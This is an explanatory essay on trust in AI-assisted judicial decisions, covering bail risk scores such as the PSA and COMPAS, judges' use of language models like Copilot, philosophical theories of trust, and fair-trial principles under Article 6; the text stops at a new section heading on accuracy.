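# Sources of Trust When Judges and AI Decide Together

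## Where AI enters a court's decision, and what trust means there

In AI-assisted judging, a judge uses software to predict, find, summarise or draft something that bears on a case, but keeps the final say. The older tools are risk assessment instruments, which use statistics to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. American courts use these scores to help decide pretrial release, sentencing and parole. More recently, judges in several countries have begun using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, on the paperwork of ordinary cases.

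In both forms, the decision affects people who did not choose the tool. A defendant may wait for trial in jail partly because of a number the tool produced, and a taxpayer may lose an application that the judge first read about in a machine-generated summary. Whether they have good reason to trust the decision depends on what the tool did and what the judge did with its output, and they can usually see little of either.

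### A score at a bail hearing

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what conditions. American discussion of how scores might help judges decide focuses mostly on two instruments, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS.

The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research for courts that use the tool, lists nine factors, including a pending charge at the time of arrest, earlier convictions, earlier missed court dates and an earlier sentence to incarceration. The tool produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a raised likelihood of arrest for a violent offence.

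Anyone with the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) can work out a defendant's scores by hand. For example, a hypothetical 22-year-old is arrested for shoplifting while another charge is pending, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, the defendant gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and the total of 7 converts to a score of 5. The violence flag stays off. If the defendant had been 23 when arrested, the new-arrest total would have been 5 and the score 4.

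A score of 5 is a statistical estimate and is not by itself a recommendation. Local officials have to write their own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so a 5 could lead to light conditions in one county and close supervision in the next.

COMPAS is a commercial package from Northpointe, now called Equivant, and agencies pick the scales they need from it. The pretrial scale that Stanford Law School (2019) described in a fact sheet takes eight inputs. Five concern charges and record. The other three reach further into the defendant's life: history of drug abuse, employment, and length of time in the community. The program multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results,

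$$\text{raw score} = a + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8,$$

then converts the sum into a score from 1 to 10 and a label of low, medium or high. Equivant made the inputs public but gave the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders.

A COMPAS score is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (Northpointe, 2012) explains that a person who scores 4 looks less risky than 60% of a comparison group and more risky than 30% of it. A 4 does not mean a 40% chance of anything. The pretrial scale also counts a missed court date and a new felony arrest as one outcome, "pretrial misconduct". A forgetful defendant and a dangerous one can therefore get the same score, although a reminder might be enough to get the forgetful one to court.

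The risk assessment tools used in criminal justice are simple by the standards of 2026. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, found that most of those in use rely on classical statistics. It identified only one real-world system built on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### A language model in chambers

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal's Tax Chamber in England, decided a document request in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case involved eleven linked appeals concerning offshore trusts and some £15 million of tax. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the revenue authority, to search for and hand over more of its old correspondence, and McNall granted part of their request. At the end of the decision, under the heading "The use of AI", he explained that he had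 used AI in producing it, principally to summarise the documents. The guidance for judges pointed him to Copilot Chat, on a private judicial platform. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine".

He also explained why he thought the case was suitable. It was a discrete procedural matter, the parties had agreed to a decision on the papers, and he had heard no witnesses and did not have to assess anyone's honesty. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, calls him the first judge in England and Wales to confirm the use of Copilot in a reported decision.

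A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. When asked to summarise a party's submissions, it builds the summary piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The summary reads fluently and is often accurate, but the same process can produce a citation that looks right and refers to no real case, known as a hallucination. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision contained such citations. The judge had used AI to write the decision, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026).

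A summary has no point tables to check it against, as a PSA score does, so the judge has to go back to the documents and do some of the reading that the summary was supposed to save. This was feasible for McNall, who had five written submissions and their enclosures. It would be much harder with a file of ten thousand pages, which is also where a judge would be most tempted to use a summary.

### How close the tool comes to the decision

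Forms of AI assistance can be ranked by how close they come to the outcome, and finding information is the furthest from it. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) quotes a Florida magistrate judge, Anthony Porcelli, who used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. The judge still reads the tool's results but doesn't see any relevant material it missed.

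Summarising brings AI closer to the decision, because every summary leaves things out and the model makes the first selection of what matters. Recommending brings it closer still. A local matrix, for example, converts a PSA score into a proposed outcome that the judge can accept or reject. A procedure in which a human consults a machine's recommendation but makes the final decision is called a hybrid procedure.

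Drafting reasons brings the tool closer still to the decision, and it matters a good deal whether the judge decides before seeing the draft. A judge who has settled the outcome and asks for a draft is getting help with the writing. A judge who sees the draft first also receives a recommendation and the arguments for it. Judges sometimes discover while writing that they cannot justify the result they had in mind, and a judge who receives finished prose may never discover this. At the highest level of involvement, the tool makes the decision, which does not happen in either of the two settings, at least formally.

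The ranking measures how close a use of AI is to the decision, not how dangerous it is. A search that misses the controlling precedent can do more damage than a clumsy draft that the judge rewrites. Still, courts' rules roughly follow the ranking. Lee reports that Quebec's courts now let judges use generative AI to revise or translate text they have written themselves, do administrative work and locate information in specified sources. The courts forbid it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome and drafting the reasons.

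### Who was using what by late 2026

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Judges preferred products built for lawyers to general chatbots. These percentages are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sample replied, including only six appeal judges. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more or less likely to reply than others.

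The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 American judges in late 2025. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all of them used generative AI, mostly for chores such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. These judges were early adopters, so the interviews don't show how common such uses are. By March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, federal judges were also trying generative AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

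Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot Chat since April 2025. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described four uses, according to Sargeant: transcription, spotting combinations of details that would identify someone in an anonymised judgment, finding inconsistencies in a draft, and searching emails and files. None of these involves recommending an outcome, which fits the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's promise, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026, that AI will support but not replace judicial decisions. Sargeant counted 45 tools in use or in development across UK administrative, civil and family justice, and found public evaluations for only a small minority.

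Elsewhere, judges have started using AI before rules are in place. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that one South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments, and that the judiciary's draft AI policy was still unfinished in October 2026.

### What the judge knows and the tool does not

A judge and a risk score can disagree because they start from different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set this out in a simple scheme. Let $Y$ be the event to predict, for instance whether the defendant fails to appear. The tool has only recorded facts, $X$: age, charges, criminal history. The judge has those too, along with facts that nobody entered in the data, $U$, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also exposed to noise, $\varepsilon$: fatigue, the defendant's demeanour, anything that is salient but says little or nothing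 about the outcome. The two predictions are then

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon),$$

where $M$ stands for the machine, $H$ for the human, and $f$ and $g$ for the ways in which each turns information into a prediction.

Under this scheme, a judge can know more than the tool without predicting better. $U$ should improve the judge's predictions and $\varepsilon$ should worsen them, but the judge receives them mixed together. Remorse is listed as a useful fact and demeanour as noise, yet a judge mostly reads remorse from demeanour. A lowered head may be a real sign that this person will come back to court, or it may be tiredness after a night in a cell, and the two look alike from the bench. When a judge overrides a score by departing from the tool's recommendation, it is unclear whether $U$ or $\varepsilon$ led the judge to do so.

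Northpointe accepted early on that $U$ exists. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* told agencies to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases (an expectation, not a measured rate) because of circumstances the computer does not account for, and to record a reason each time.

A judge and the formula can also disagree over the same $X$, because $f$ and $g$ differ. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man with five arrests for violence or weapons, first arrested at 33, falls in the third decile for violent reoffending. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with the same history of violence, he would fall in the eighth. Many judges would probably look at the violence first, while the formula puts great weight on age.

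The prediction alone does not determine the judge's decision, because judges may also weigh deterrence or retribution. A judge may fully accept a defendant's high score and still release the defendant because the judge thinks detention is out of proportion to a shoplifting charge.

The scheme was built for risk scores and only partly applies to language models. McNall's reasons for calling his case suitable nearly amount to a claim that $U$ was nearly empty, since there was no hearing and there were no witnesses, so the papers held almost everything. But a judge who works from a summary and does not return to the papers has less than $X$, so the tool reduces the information the judge sees, whereas a risk score adds to it. There is also no $Y$, because no later event shows whether a summary gave an argument its due weight. A risk score can be checked against whether a released defendant appears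 in court.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Everyday speech runs these three words together.

Reliance means acting on a tool's output, whatever one thinks of it. A judge relies on the PSA when she sets the conditions in the local matrix because the chief judge expects her to, even if she thinks the scores are worthless.

Trust means accepting vulnerability to another's performance or conduct while expecting it to be good. For example, a party who agrees to a decision without a hearing trusts the judge to read the papers carefully, and will bear the loss if the judge does not. On some accounts, a breach of trust must also count as betrayal, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it.

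Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make something deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A risk score has such properties if it predicts well in a given county and its makers state its limits honestly, even if no judge there reads it.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. The unread score is trustworthy, but nobody trusts it or relies on it. If the sceptical judge's scores really are worthless, she relies on them even though she doesn't trust them and they don't deserve trust. A defendant who sincerely expects a badly built score to be fair to him trusts it, but his trust is misplaced, and he doesn't rely on the score because he has no output to act on.

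Real cases tend to combine reliance and trust. In *Elden v HMRC*, which the tax-information site Ross Martin summarises, a taxpayer told the tribunal that he had relied fully on his accountants and had contributed nothing to the written argument filed for him. The argument contained inaccurate case summaries and irrelevant authorities, and the accountants later admitted that AI had been used. The taxpayer relied on his accountants and, it seems, trusted them, though their work did not deserve it. He may never have thought about the software.

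That is typical of courts, where most of the trust at stake is between people, even when a tool strains it.

| Who trusts | Whom | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Vendor, court staff, lawyers | Supply a tool that works as described, enter correct data, cite real cases |
| Parties | Judge, their own lawyers | Consider the case itself and not only the output; notice errors and object |
| Lawyers | Judge, opposing lawyers | Be open about any use of AI that affects the case; check what they file |
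| Appeal court | Judge below | Give the reasons that actually led to the decision |
| Public | Courts as an institution | Choose tools with care and correct mistakes |
| Vendor | Judges and court staff | Use the tool for its intended purpose and read its scores correctly |

McNall's disclosure is relevant to several of these. The parties, and any appeal court, could see from it that a model had summarised the documents and that the judge had checked the result. But the decision does not reproduce the summaries, so readers have to trust the judge's checking.

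Three properties could justify that kind of trust. Accuracy is how closely predictions, summaries and decisions match the facts or law they concern. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a system produced its output. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and can face review, correction or sanction.

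## Trust in a system and trust within a procedure

Many philosophers think that people can rely on a tool, as a judge relies on the courtroom clock, but cannot trust it. If they are right, accuracy, interpretability and accountability cannot justify trust in a risk score or a Copilot summary. Trust in the system, meaning a person's trust that a tool performs its task well, would be a loose name for reliance. The trust that matters in court would then be trust within the procedure, which is the trust that parties, lawyers, judges and the public place in one another and in the rules of a proceeding.

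### The argument for reliance only

The argument has three premises:

1. A breach of trust warrants a sense of betrayal, while a failure of mere reliance warrants only disappointment.
2. Only something with good will or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Court tools have neither good will nor commitments.

It follows that people can rely on court tools but cannot trust them.

The contrast between betrayal and disappointment owes much to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example is Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will towards us, not only on their habits or fears. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may keep buying there because they have to eat, and they may count on new security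 guards to scare poisoners off. They used to trust other people, but now they rely on those people's fear.

In 2014, Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment as the basis of trust. In one of her examples, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no claim on her. If the two have talked about looking forward to tomorrow's lunch, the colleague may have taken on a commitment, and she owes an apology when she brings nothing. A shelf makes no commitments, so it makes no sense to feel betrayed when it gives way under a vase.

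Commitment is a better basis for trust in courts than good will. A judge has sworn to hear cases fairly, and a defendant can hold her to that even if he is sure she dislikes him.

Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that patients can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems have no good will towards patients and no motivation to act in their interests. The same reasoning applies to courts. A Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score of 5 comes from adding up points, and the total would be the same whether or not anyone's liberty depended on it.

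### Whether trust needs the possibility of betrayal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust. Some philosophers disagree, including Paul Faulkner, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. He distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through, and a failure warrants only disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party *ought* to come through, and only this kind can be betrayed. A judge who expects a score to predict well has predictive trust in it, which Faulkner counts as real trust.

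In 1995, the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust more broadly still, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person who trusts. Their definition does not require that betrayal be possible, but they named three grounds for finding someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. A risk score can have ability, but benevolence and integrity have to come from people, so even this account only partly fits a tool.

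The definitions differ on whether a person can trust something while checking it. Philosophers often hold that close monitoring drives out trust, so someone who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure the friend drives straight home has stopped trusting the friend. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that Mayer and his co-authors separated trust from monitoring, so a person can do both at once. By their definition, Christopher McNall, the English tax judge who checked his Copilot summaries, could say that he trusted Copilot. On the stricter view, he relied on it without trusting it, which is roughly what courts ask of judges when they tell them to check everything a model produces.

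Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, objected to broad definitions for a different reason. In her draft *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she argues that if "trustworthy" covers anyone likely to do the job, whether from fear, habit, vanity or kindness, the word groups together people who have nothing else in common, so it explains nothing and gives no guidance on how to make people more trustworthy. The objection is strong for people but weaker for tools, which have no motives to sort. The word "reliable" already describes a tool that is likely to do its job, and courts can measure reliability.

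### Whether a tool can betray anyone

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) based their definition of trust in AI on Hawley's idea of commitment, which they call a contract. A contract can be any useful behaviour that people expect from a model, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe that the model can keep it and accept vulnerability to what the model does. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues write that the person feels "betrayed" when this belief turns out to be false.

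People no doubt feel this way, but the argument for reliance concerns only whether the feeling is warranted, and a driver who feels betrayed by his car is mistaken. Jacovi and colleagues say that "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, which means the commitment lies with people. They also limit their account to systems that users credit with intentions, and treat trust in other automation as reliance. By that test, a judge who adds up PSA points relies on the tool, while a judge who is used to chatting with Copilot may trust it. This difference lies in how the judges see their tools and does not show that Copilot has an obligation to anyone.

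*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) defends the opposite conclusion, that a robot can disappoint but cannot strictly speaking betray, arguing that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm. This definition is too demanding. A judge who dozes through a defendant's evidence betrays his trust without wishing him any harm, because she was committed to listening and didn't.

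A more direct challenge is that tools might have commitments. Simion and Kelp (2023) argued that artefacts have functions, some from their design and some from their history, and that each function brings norms the artefact is obliged to meet. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) doubt that a tool can have obligations in the sense that trustworthiness requires. Their doubt seems right. If a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire because the landlord never put a battery in it, the alarm has failed at its function, but the landlord, not the alarm, has wronged the people asleep upstairs.

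Language models make it less certain that every court tool lacks good will and commitments. Jones held in 1996 that people can trust only agents, but she specified that these could be "natural or artificial". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues show that AI developers disagree about which of their systems are agents. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discusses Claude as if it were a person, while the researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its having no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person.

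Courts can also leave open whether a model can commit itself to anything. Suppose a model did commit itself to summarising fairly, and then left out a taxpayer's best argument. The taxpayer could not appeal against the model or have it disciplined, so he would still depend on the judge's commitment to go back to the documents.

### Trusting the people behind the tool

A defendant who says he doesn't trust COMPAS may mean that he doesn't trust the people behind it, such as the developers who set the weights, the officials who bought the software or the clerk who typed in his record. This reading makes sense of what he says, because all of them can make commitments and break them, and it gives him someone to complain to.

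A judge's trust in a tool can differ from her trust in its makers. She may think the developer honest and careful but still doubt the tool's score, because even a well-meaning developer cannot be sure that a formula fitted to one county's records will predict well in another. She may also think the developer dishonest but rely on the score because independent testers have checked it.

It also matters to whom the people responsible for the tool made their commitments. A vendor has a contract with the court or agency that buys its product, but usually not with the defendant it scores.

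Another difficulty is that the "people" are often an organisation. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. Jones, by contrast, was willing to say that firms and government bodies have wills. If Hawley was right, when a defendant traces his distrust of a score to the company that sells it, the company is just another thing he can rely on or not.

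So the argument that judges rely on risk scores rather than trust them holds only if trust includes the possibility of betrayal. On a thinner notion, judges can trust scores, even though nobody can resent a score for failing. The choice of word has some practical importance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see software as human-like. A judge who thinks of a summary as a colleague's work may feel that checking it would be rude, or at least unnecessary.

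### Rich trustworthiness

A judge has commitments, so she can be trustworthy in the full sense, and using a tool can make her more or less trustworthy. Writers on courts now tend to use the definition from Jones's 2012 article on trustworthiness, in which a person $B$ is trustworthy with respect to $A$ in a domain $D$ if and only if $B$ is competent in $D$ and would treat the fact that $A$ is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as $A$ expects. Other reasons can still outweigh a compelling one.

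Morin-Martel (2023), in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, applied this definition to bail, where $B$ is the judge, $A$ is the defendant and $D$ is the bail decision. The defendant can reasonably count on the judge to assess his case fairly and to consider what detention would do to his life, but not to release him regardless of the facts, since the public is also counting on her. A risk score can meet only the competence half of the definition, because it does not account for harms to the defendant such as losing his job while in jail.

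Jones went on to describe rich trustworthiness, which also requires a person to signal reliably what others can and cannot count on her for. Someone who is competent but gives no sign of it is of little use to people looking for help, and someone who signals skills she lacks is dangerous. To signal well, a person has to know where her competence ends. Jones's draft adds that institutions can help, because certification boards and watchdogs that work properly signal the competence of the people they certify.

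Language models give poor signals of their reliability, since an invented citation reads as confidently as a real one. People can supply some of the missing information by publishing a tool's error rates or by stating, as the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* does, how often they expect staff to disagree with the tool. This helps only judges who know the information and remember it when deciding a case.

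Morin-Martel argues that a judge can become more trustworthy by using a good tool. He proposes a "judge assistance system", modelled on software that warns a driver who drifts out of lane. The system would give no warning in most cases, but it would alert the judge if she were about to release a defendant with a very high predicted risk or detain one with a very low risk. She would still make the decision. The warning should improve her competence by prompting her to ask whether she has given too much weight to something vivid, like a defendant who avoids eye contact. Consulting the system would also show that she knows the limits of unaided judgment. Morin-Martel compares her to an eye surgeon, whom patients would rightly avoid if she boasted of operating without modern instruments.

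One objection is that the judge would be relying on something she doesn't understand. He answers that judges already do this with DNA evidence and expert witnesses. He concedes that lawyers can cross-examine an expert, who may also face legal consequences for bad testimony. In place of these checks, he would have institutions audit the algorithm.

The argument about competence depends on the tool being good, and the bail algorithm that Morin-Martel has in mind was a research model that no court had adopted. The argument about rich trustworthiness also requires that other people know the judge uses the system, because it relies on signalling. A judge who uses the system without telling anyone may decide better, but she has signalled nothing to the defendant.

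### Why losing parties accept decisions

Opposing parties rarely trust each other, and some philosophers would say that trust between antagonists is impossible. Yet most parties come to court, argue their case and do what the judge orders, even when they lose.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered an explanation in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969). By legitimacy he meant a general readiness to accept decisions, within certain limits, before knowing what they will be. A court procedure produces this readiness step by step. The outcome is open at the start, so each side has a reason to take part. To do so, the parties have to act out roles by filing claims, answering questions and addressing the judge as someone entitled to decide. Each step commits them a little further and narrows what they can later dispute. By the time the judge rules, the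 loser has spent months treating the process as binding. She can still complain, but few people will join her because they will see her as someone who had her chance and lost.

Luhmann described how courts get people to accept decisions. He did not think the loser had to be convinced, or even content, and his account leaves open whether the decisions deserve acceptance. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, instead uses "legitimacy" to mean the justification of authority, and treats trust as the public's response to how institutions behave. She describes trust in courts as largely impersonal. People who have never met a judge may trust the courts because they expect competence and integrity from the system as a whole.

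If Luhmann was right, a tool threatens acceptance when it makes the outcome look settled in advance. Suppose a defendant learns that his judge follows the tool's score in nearly every case. Even if the score is very accurate, the hearing now looks to him like a ceremony held after the decision. He has no reason to play his part in it, and afterwards he can tell his friends, with some justification, that he never had a chance.

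### Voice, neutrality, respect and motives

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what makes people regard a procedure as fair. His work followed laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, described in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025). However the trial ended, participants judged the outcome fairer if the trial was adversarial, with the parties controlling the evidence and arguments, than if it was inquisitorial, with the judge controlling them. Later field studies found that people who thought a court's procedure was fair were more willing to accept and obey its decision.

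Tyler identified four things people look for: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. These overlap with the duties that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights places on courts. Article 6(1) gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as imposing further duties, including adversarial proceedings, equality of arms between the parties and a reasoned judgment.

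**Voice** is the chance to present one's evidence and point of view, even when it is unlikely to change the result. A tool can help people use it, for instance by translating a witness statement or organising an unrepresented party's muddled points. But it can also make their voice pointless. Morin-Martel thinks that a normal hearing would hardly count as giving voice if the judge then gave the arguments very little weight next to the algorithm's prediction. A summary that omits a party's best point can do similar damage before the judge has read the file. In law, voice takes the form of a right to know and comment on material put before the court to influence its decision. In *Krčmář and Others v the Czech Republic* (2000), the Court found a breach of Article 6 because the Czech Constitutional Court had gathered documents itself without showing them to the parties.

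**Neutrality** is even-handed, consistent and factual treatment. A simple risk score has an advantage here because the same answers always give the same number. Language models lack this advantage because their outputs can vary for the same input. Consistent treatment can still be unfair. Winter (2022) explains in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that a formula that leaves out race can still discriminate indirectly by using criteria, such as education or postcode, that past discrimination has shaped.

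Article 6 requires courts to be independent as well as impartial. Winter thinks that AI's greatest long-term threat to courts is to their independence, as power shifts from human judges to advanced systems. This problem already exists on a small scale, since a judge who always follows the local matrix for PSA scores lets the officials who wrote it make part of the decision.

**Respect**, or standing, means being treated politely, as a full member of society with rights. A tool working in the background mostly doesn't affect this. It may even help if it saves the judge an hour of paperwork and she spends it listening. Respect suffers when the person can't reach a human being. Flórez Rojas opens her article with *Please Hold*, a 2020 short film in which a police drone wrongly arrests a man, who then can't find anyone to talk to in an automated jail.

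The argument that people can rely on a tool but not trust it leads one to expect that a tool will lack **trustworthy motives**. People want to feel that the authority is trying to be fair to them, and a tool isn't trying to do anything. At most, it can leave the judge's own effort intact. A judge who drafts her reasons and asks a model to tidy the grammar is still trying to be fair, but she isn't if she signs a machine's draft after a glance, even if the draft is excellent.

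The duty to give reasons is the closest Article 6 comes to protecting this, because reasons let a party see whether the judge dealt with his arguments. Linna and Linna (2025) hold in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that every step of a legal decision must be open to justification and control by parties, appeal courts and the public. Until recently, a detailed answer to a party's argument meant that somebody in the judge's chambers had thought about it. Such an answer is weaker evidence of that thinking when a machine can write fluent reasons.

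Article 6 also gives people a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, which is not among Tyler's four. A tool that shortens a backlog serves that right. Winter notes that many people see AI as a promising way to finally meet the requirements of a fair trial, particularly access to justice. For someone who has waited three years for a judgment, a quick decision made with AI's help may be fairer than a later one made without it.

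Tyler's findings are about how fair people think a procedure is, and people can be wrong about that. A courteous judge who had made up her mind beforehand might score well on all four. The findings also come largely from procedures run by people, and researchers have only recently begun using surveys to test how far the findings hold when a machine takes part.

### A secret adviser that is right 95% of the time

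A judge may have excellent grounds for trusting a tool, but it is less clear that those grounds help the people appearing before her.

Suppose a judge decides 85% of her cases correctly on her own. She begins to consult a tool that is right 95% of the time, always follows it and tells nobody. Over 1,000 cases, she now makes 50 mistakes instead of 150. Anyone who is about to appear before her and knows nothing yet about his case has reason to hope she uses it.

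This does not give him reason to trust the result. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by changing how good the model is and seeing whether the trust changes too. If someone replaced the judge's tool overnight with one that was right 60% of the time, the judge might notice and stop using it, but the parties would go on trusting her decisions as before. Their trust responds to the tool's quality only through the judge's vigilance, which they know nothing about. In the terms of *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, their trust may be well grounded, because it happens to fit how good the decisions are, but it is not justified, because they have no evidence for it.

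The average may also hide much lower accuracy on hard cases. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are routine and the tool gets 99% of those right, it has 891 correct answers and needs only 59 from the 100 hard cases to reach 950. A party with a hard case is then relying, without knowing it, on a tool that is little more accurate than a coin toss. If his lawyer had known about the tool, she might have pointed out that the case was unusual and warned the judge about relying on it.

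Using an AI tool to answer general questions of law is like consulting textbooks, clerks or colleagues, which judges have always done without announcing it. The parties can read the same law and argue about it. But when the tool predicts what a particular defendant will do, its output is closer to an expert report that only the judge has read, and *Krčmář* suggests how the European Court would regard that.

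Secrecy also affects whether the judge is honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider an act dishonest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons for distrust. On their account, a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest if she deliberately tells her listeners less than they need. A judge who gives true and sensible reasons but omits the prediction that settled the matter is dishonest in this sense. Baier suggested a related test, that proper trust should survive both sides becoming aware of it. The parties would probably stop trusting this judge if they learned about the prediction, even though her decisions had improved.

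Disclosure would give the parties some basis for deciding whether to trust the tool. Jacovi and colleagues use the term trust "by proxy" for cases where an expert's opinion of a model gives non-experts grounds to trust it. They note that whether to believe the expert is a matter of trust between people, and that the expert may have nothing at stake. This is often true of judges, since a wrong score can send the defendant to jail without any consequence for the judge. The parties are therefore entitled to ask for more than the judge's assurance that the tool is good, such as test results or a chance to dispute the output in their own case.

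### An award that both sides agreed to

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and they can agree on unusual methods. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

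Here the parties decide for themselves whether to rely on the machine, so trust doesn't have to pass from one person to another. They knowingly chose it and accepted the result before seeing it, which is close to what Luhmann meant by legitimacy. They may well have good reasons, since a builder waiting for payment might prefer an adequate award next month to a perfect one next year.

The parties still have to trust one person, the reviewer. They agreed to a draft that a human would review, and they cannot see her do it. If she signs it without reading it, she betrays them in the full sense that Baier and Hawley had in mind, however good the draft is.

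The agreement justifies more when the parties entered it freely. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely given up her Article 6 rights by accepting arbitration, because she could not otherwise have competed professionally. A small subcontractor who must accept a machine-drafted award to get any work from the main contractor is in a similar position, although a commercial court might be less sympathetic to a business. Even a free agreement can favour one side. A contractor that has been through fifty of these awards will have learned what kinds of document the system responds to, while the other side may be seeing it for the first time.

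### A good tool on one side only

The AI tool often belongs to a party rather than the court. Suppose a bank's lawyers have an excellent AI system and the borrower has a free chatbot or nothing. Both sides may trust the judge completely, and she may deserve it. The borrower still has a reason to distrust the proceeding, because the judge can decide only on what the two sides put before her.

The legal principle is equality of arms. Under the European Court's usual formula, from *Dombo Beheer v the Netherlands* (1993), each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent. This does not require equal budgets, and rich litigants have always hired better lawyers, but it does limit how unequal the parties can be. In *Steel and Morris v the United Kingdom* (2005), McDonald's had sued two campaigners of modest means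 for libel, in a trial that lasted 313 days. The Court found a breach of Article 6 because the campaigners had been refused legal aid and had to conduct most of the defence themselves.

It is uncertain how large an advantage AI gives. Linna and Linna think language models themselves are unlikely to give any law firm an edge, because all firms can use the same leading models. They expect large firms to gain from their own data instead. A firm can connect a model to its private archive so that it looks up similar past cases before answering. The archive is most useful in arbitration, where awards are not public and an opponent cannot build the same collection.

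AI also makes legal work much cheaper, which could help either side in a dispute. Linna and Linna cite a system for high-volume litigation that cut the time a junior lawyer needed to answer a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes. That saving would let a legal aid lawyer help many more tenants, but a landlord's firm could also use it to file many more cases against them.

Having a tool is also different from having a good one, as the errors in the accountants' AI-assisted argument in *Elden v HMRC* show.

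A judge can narrow the gap somewhat by giving the weaker side more time, asking the questions a good lawyer would have asked, or having both sides use the same court-approved research tool. If she uses a model to summarise the submissions, she has an added reason to read the weaker party's own words. The summary may leave out a good point from a rambling, handwritten argument, and its author has no lawyer to notice the omission.

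## Accuracy as a source of trust

The simplest reason to trust a tool is that it is usually right. Researchers can test this for a risk score by following released defendants and recording who misses court. But they can measure accuracy from those records in several ways, and a tool can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

### A thousand defendants

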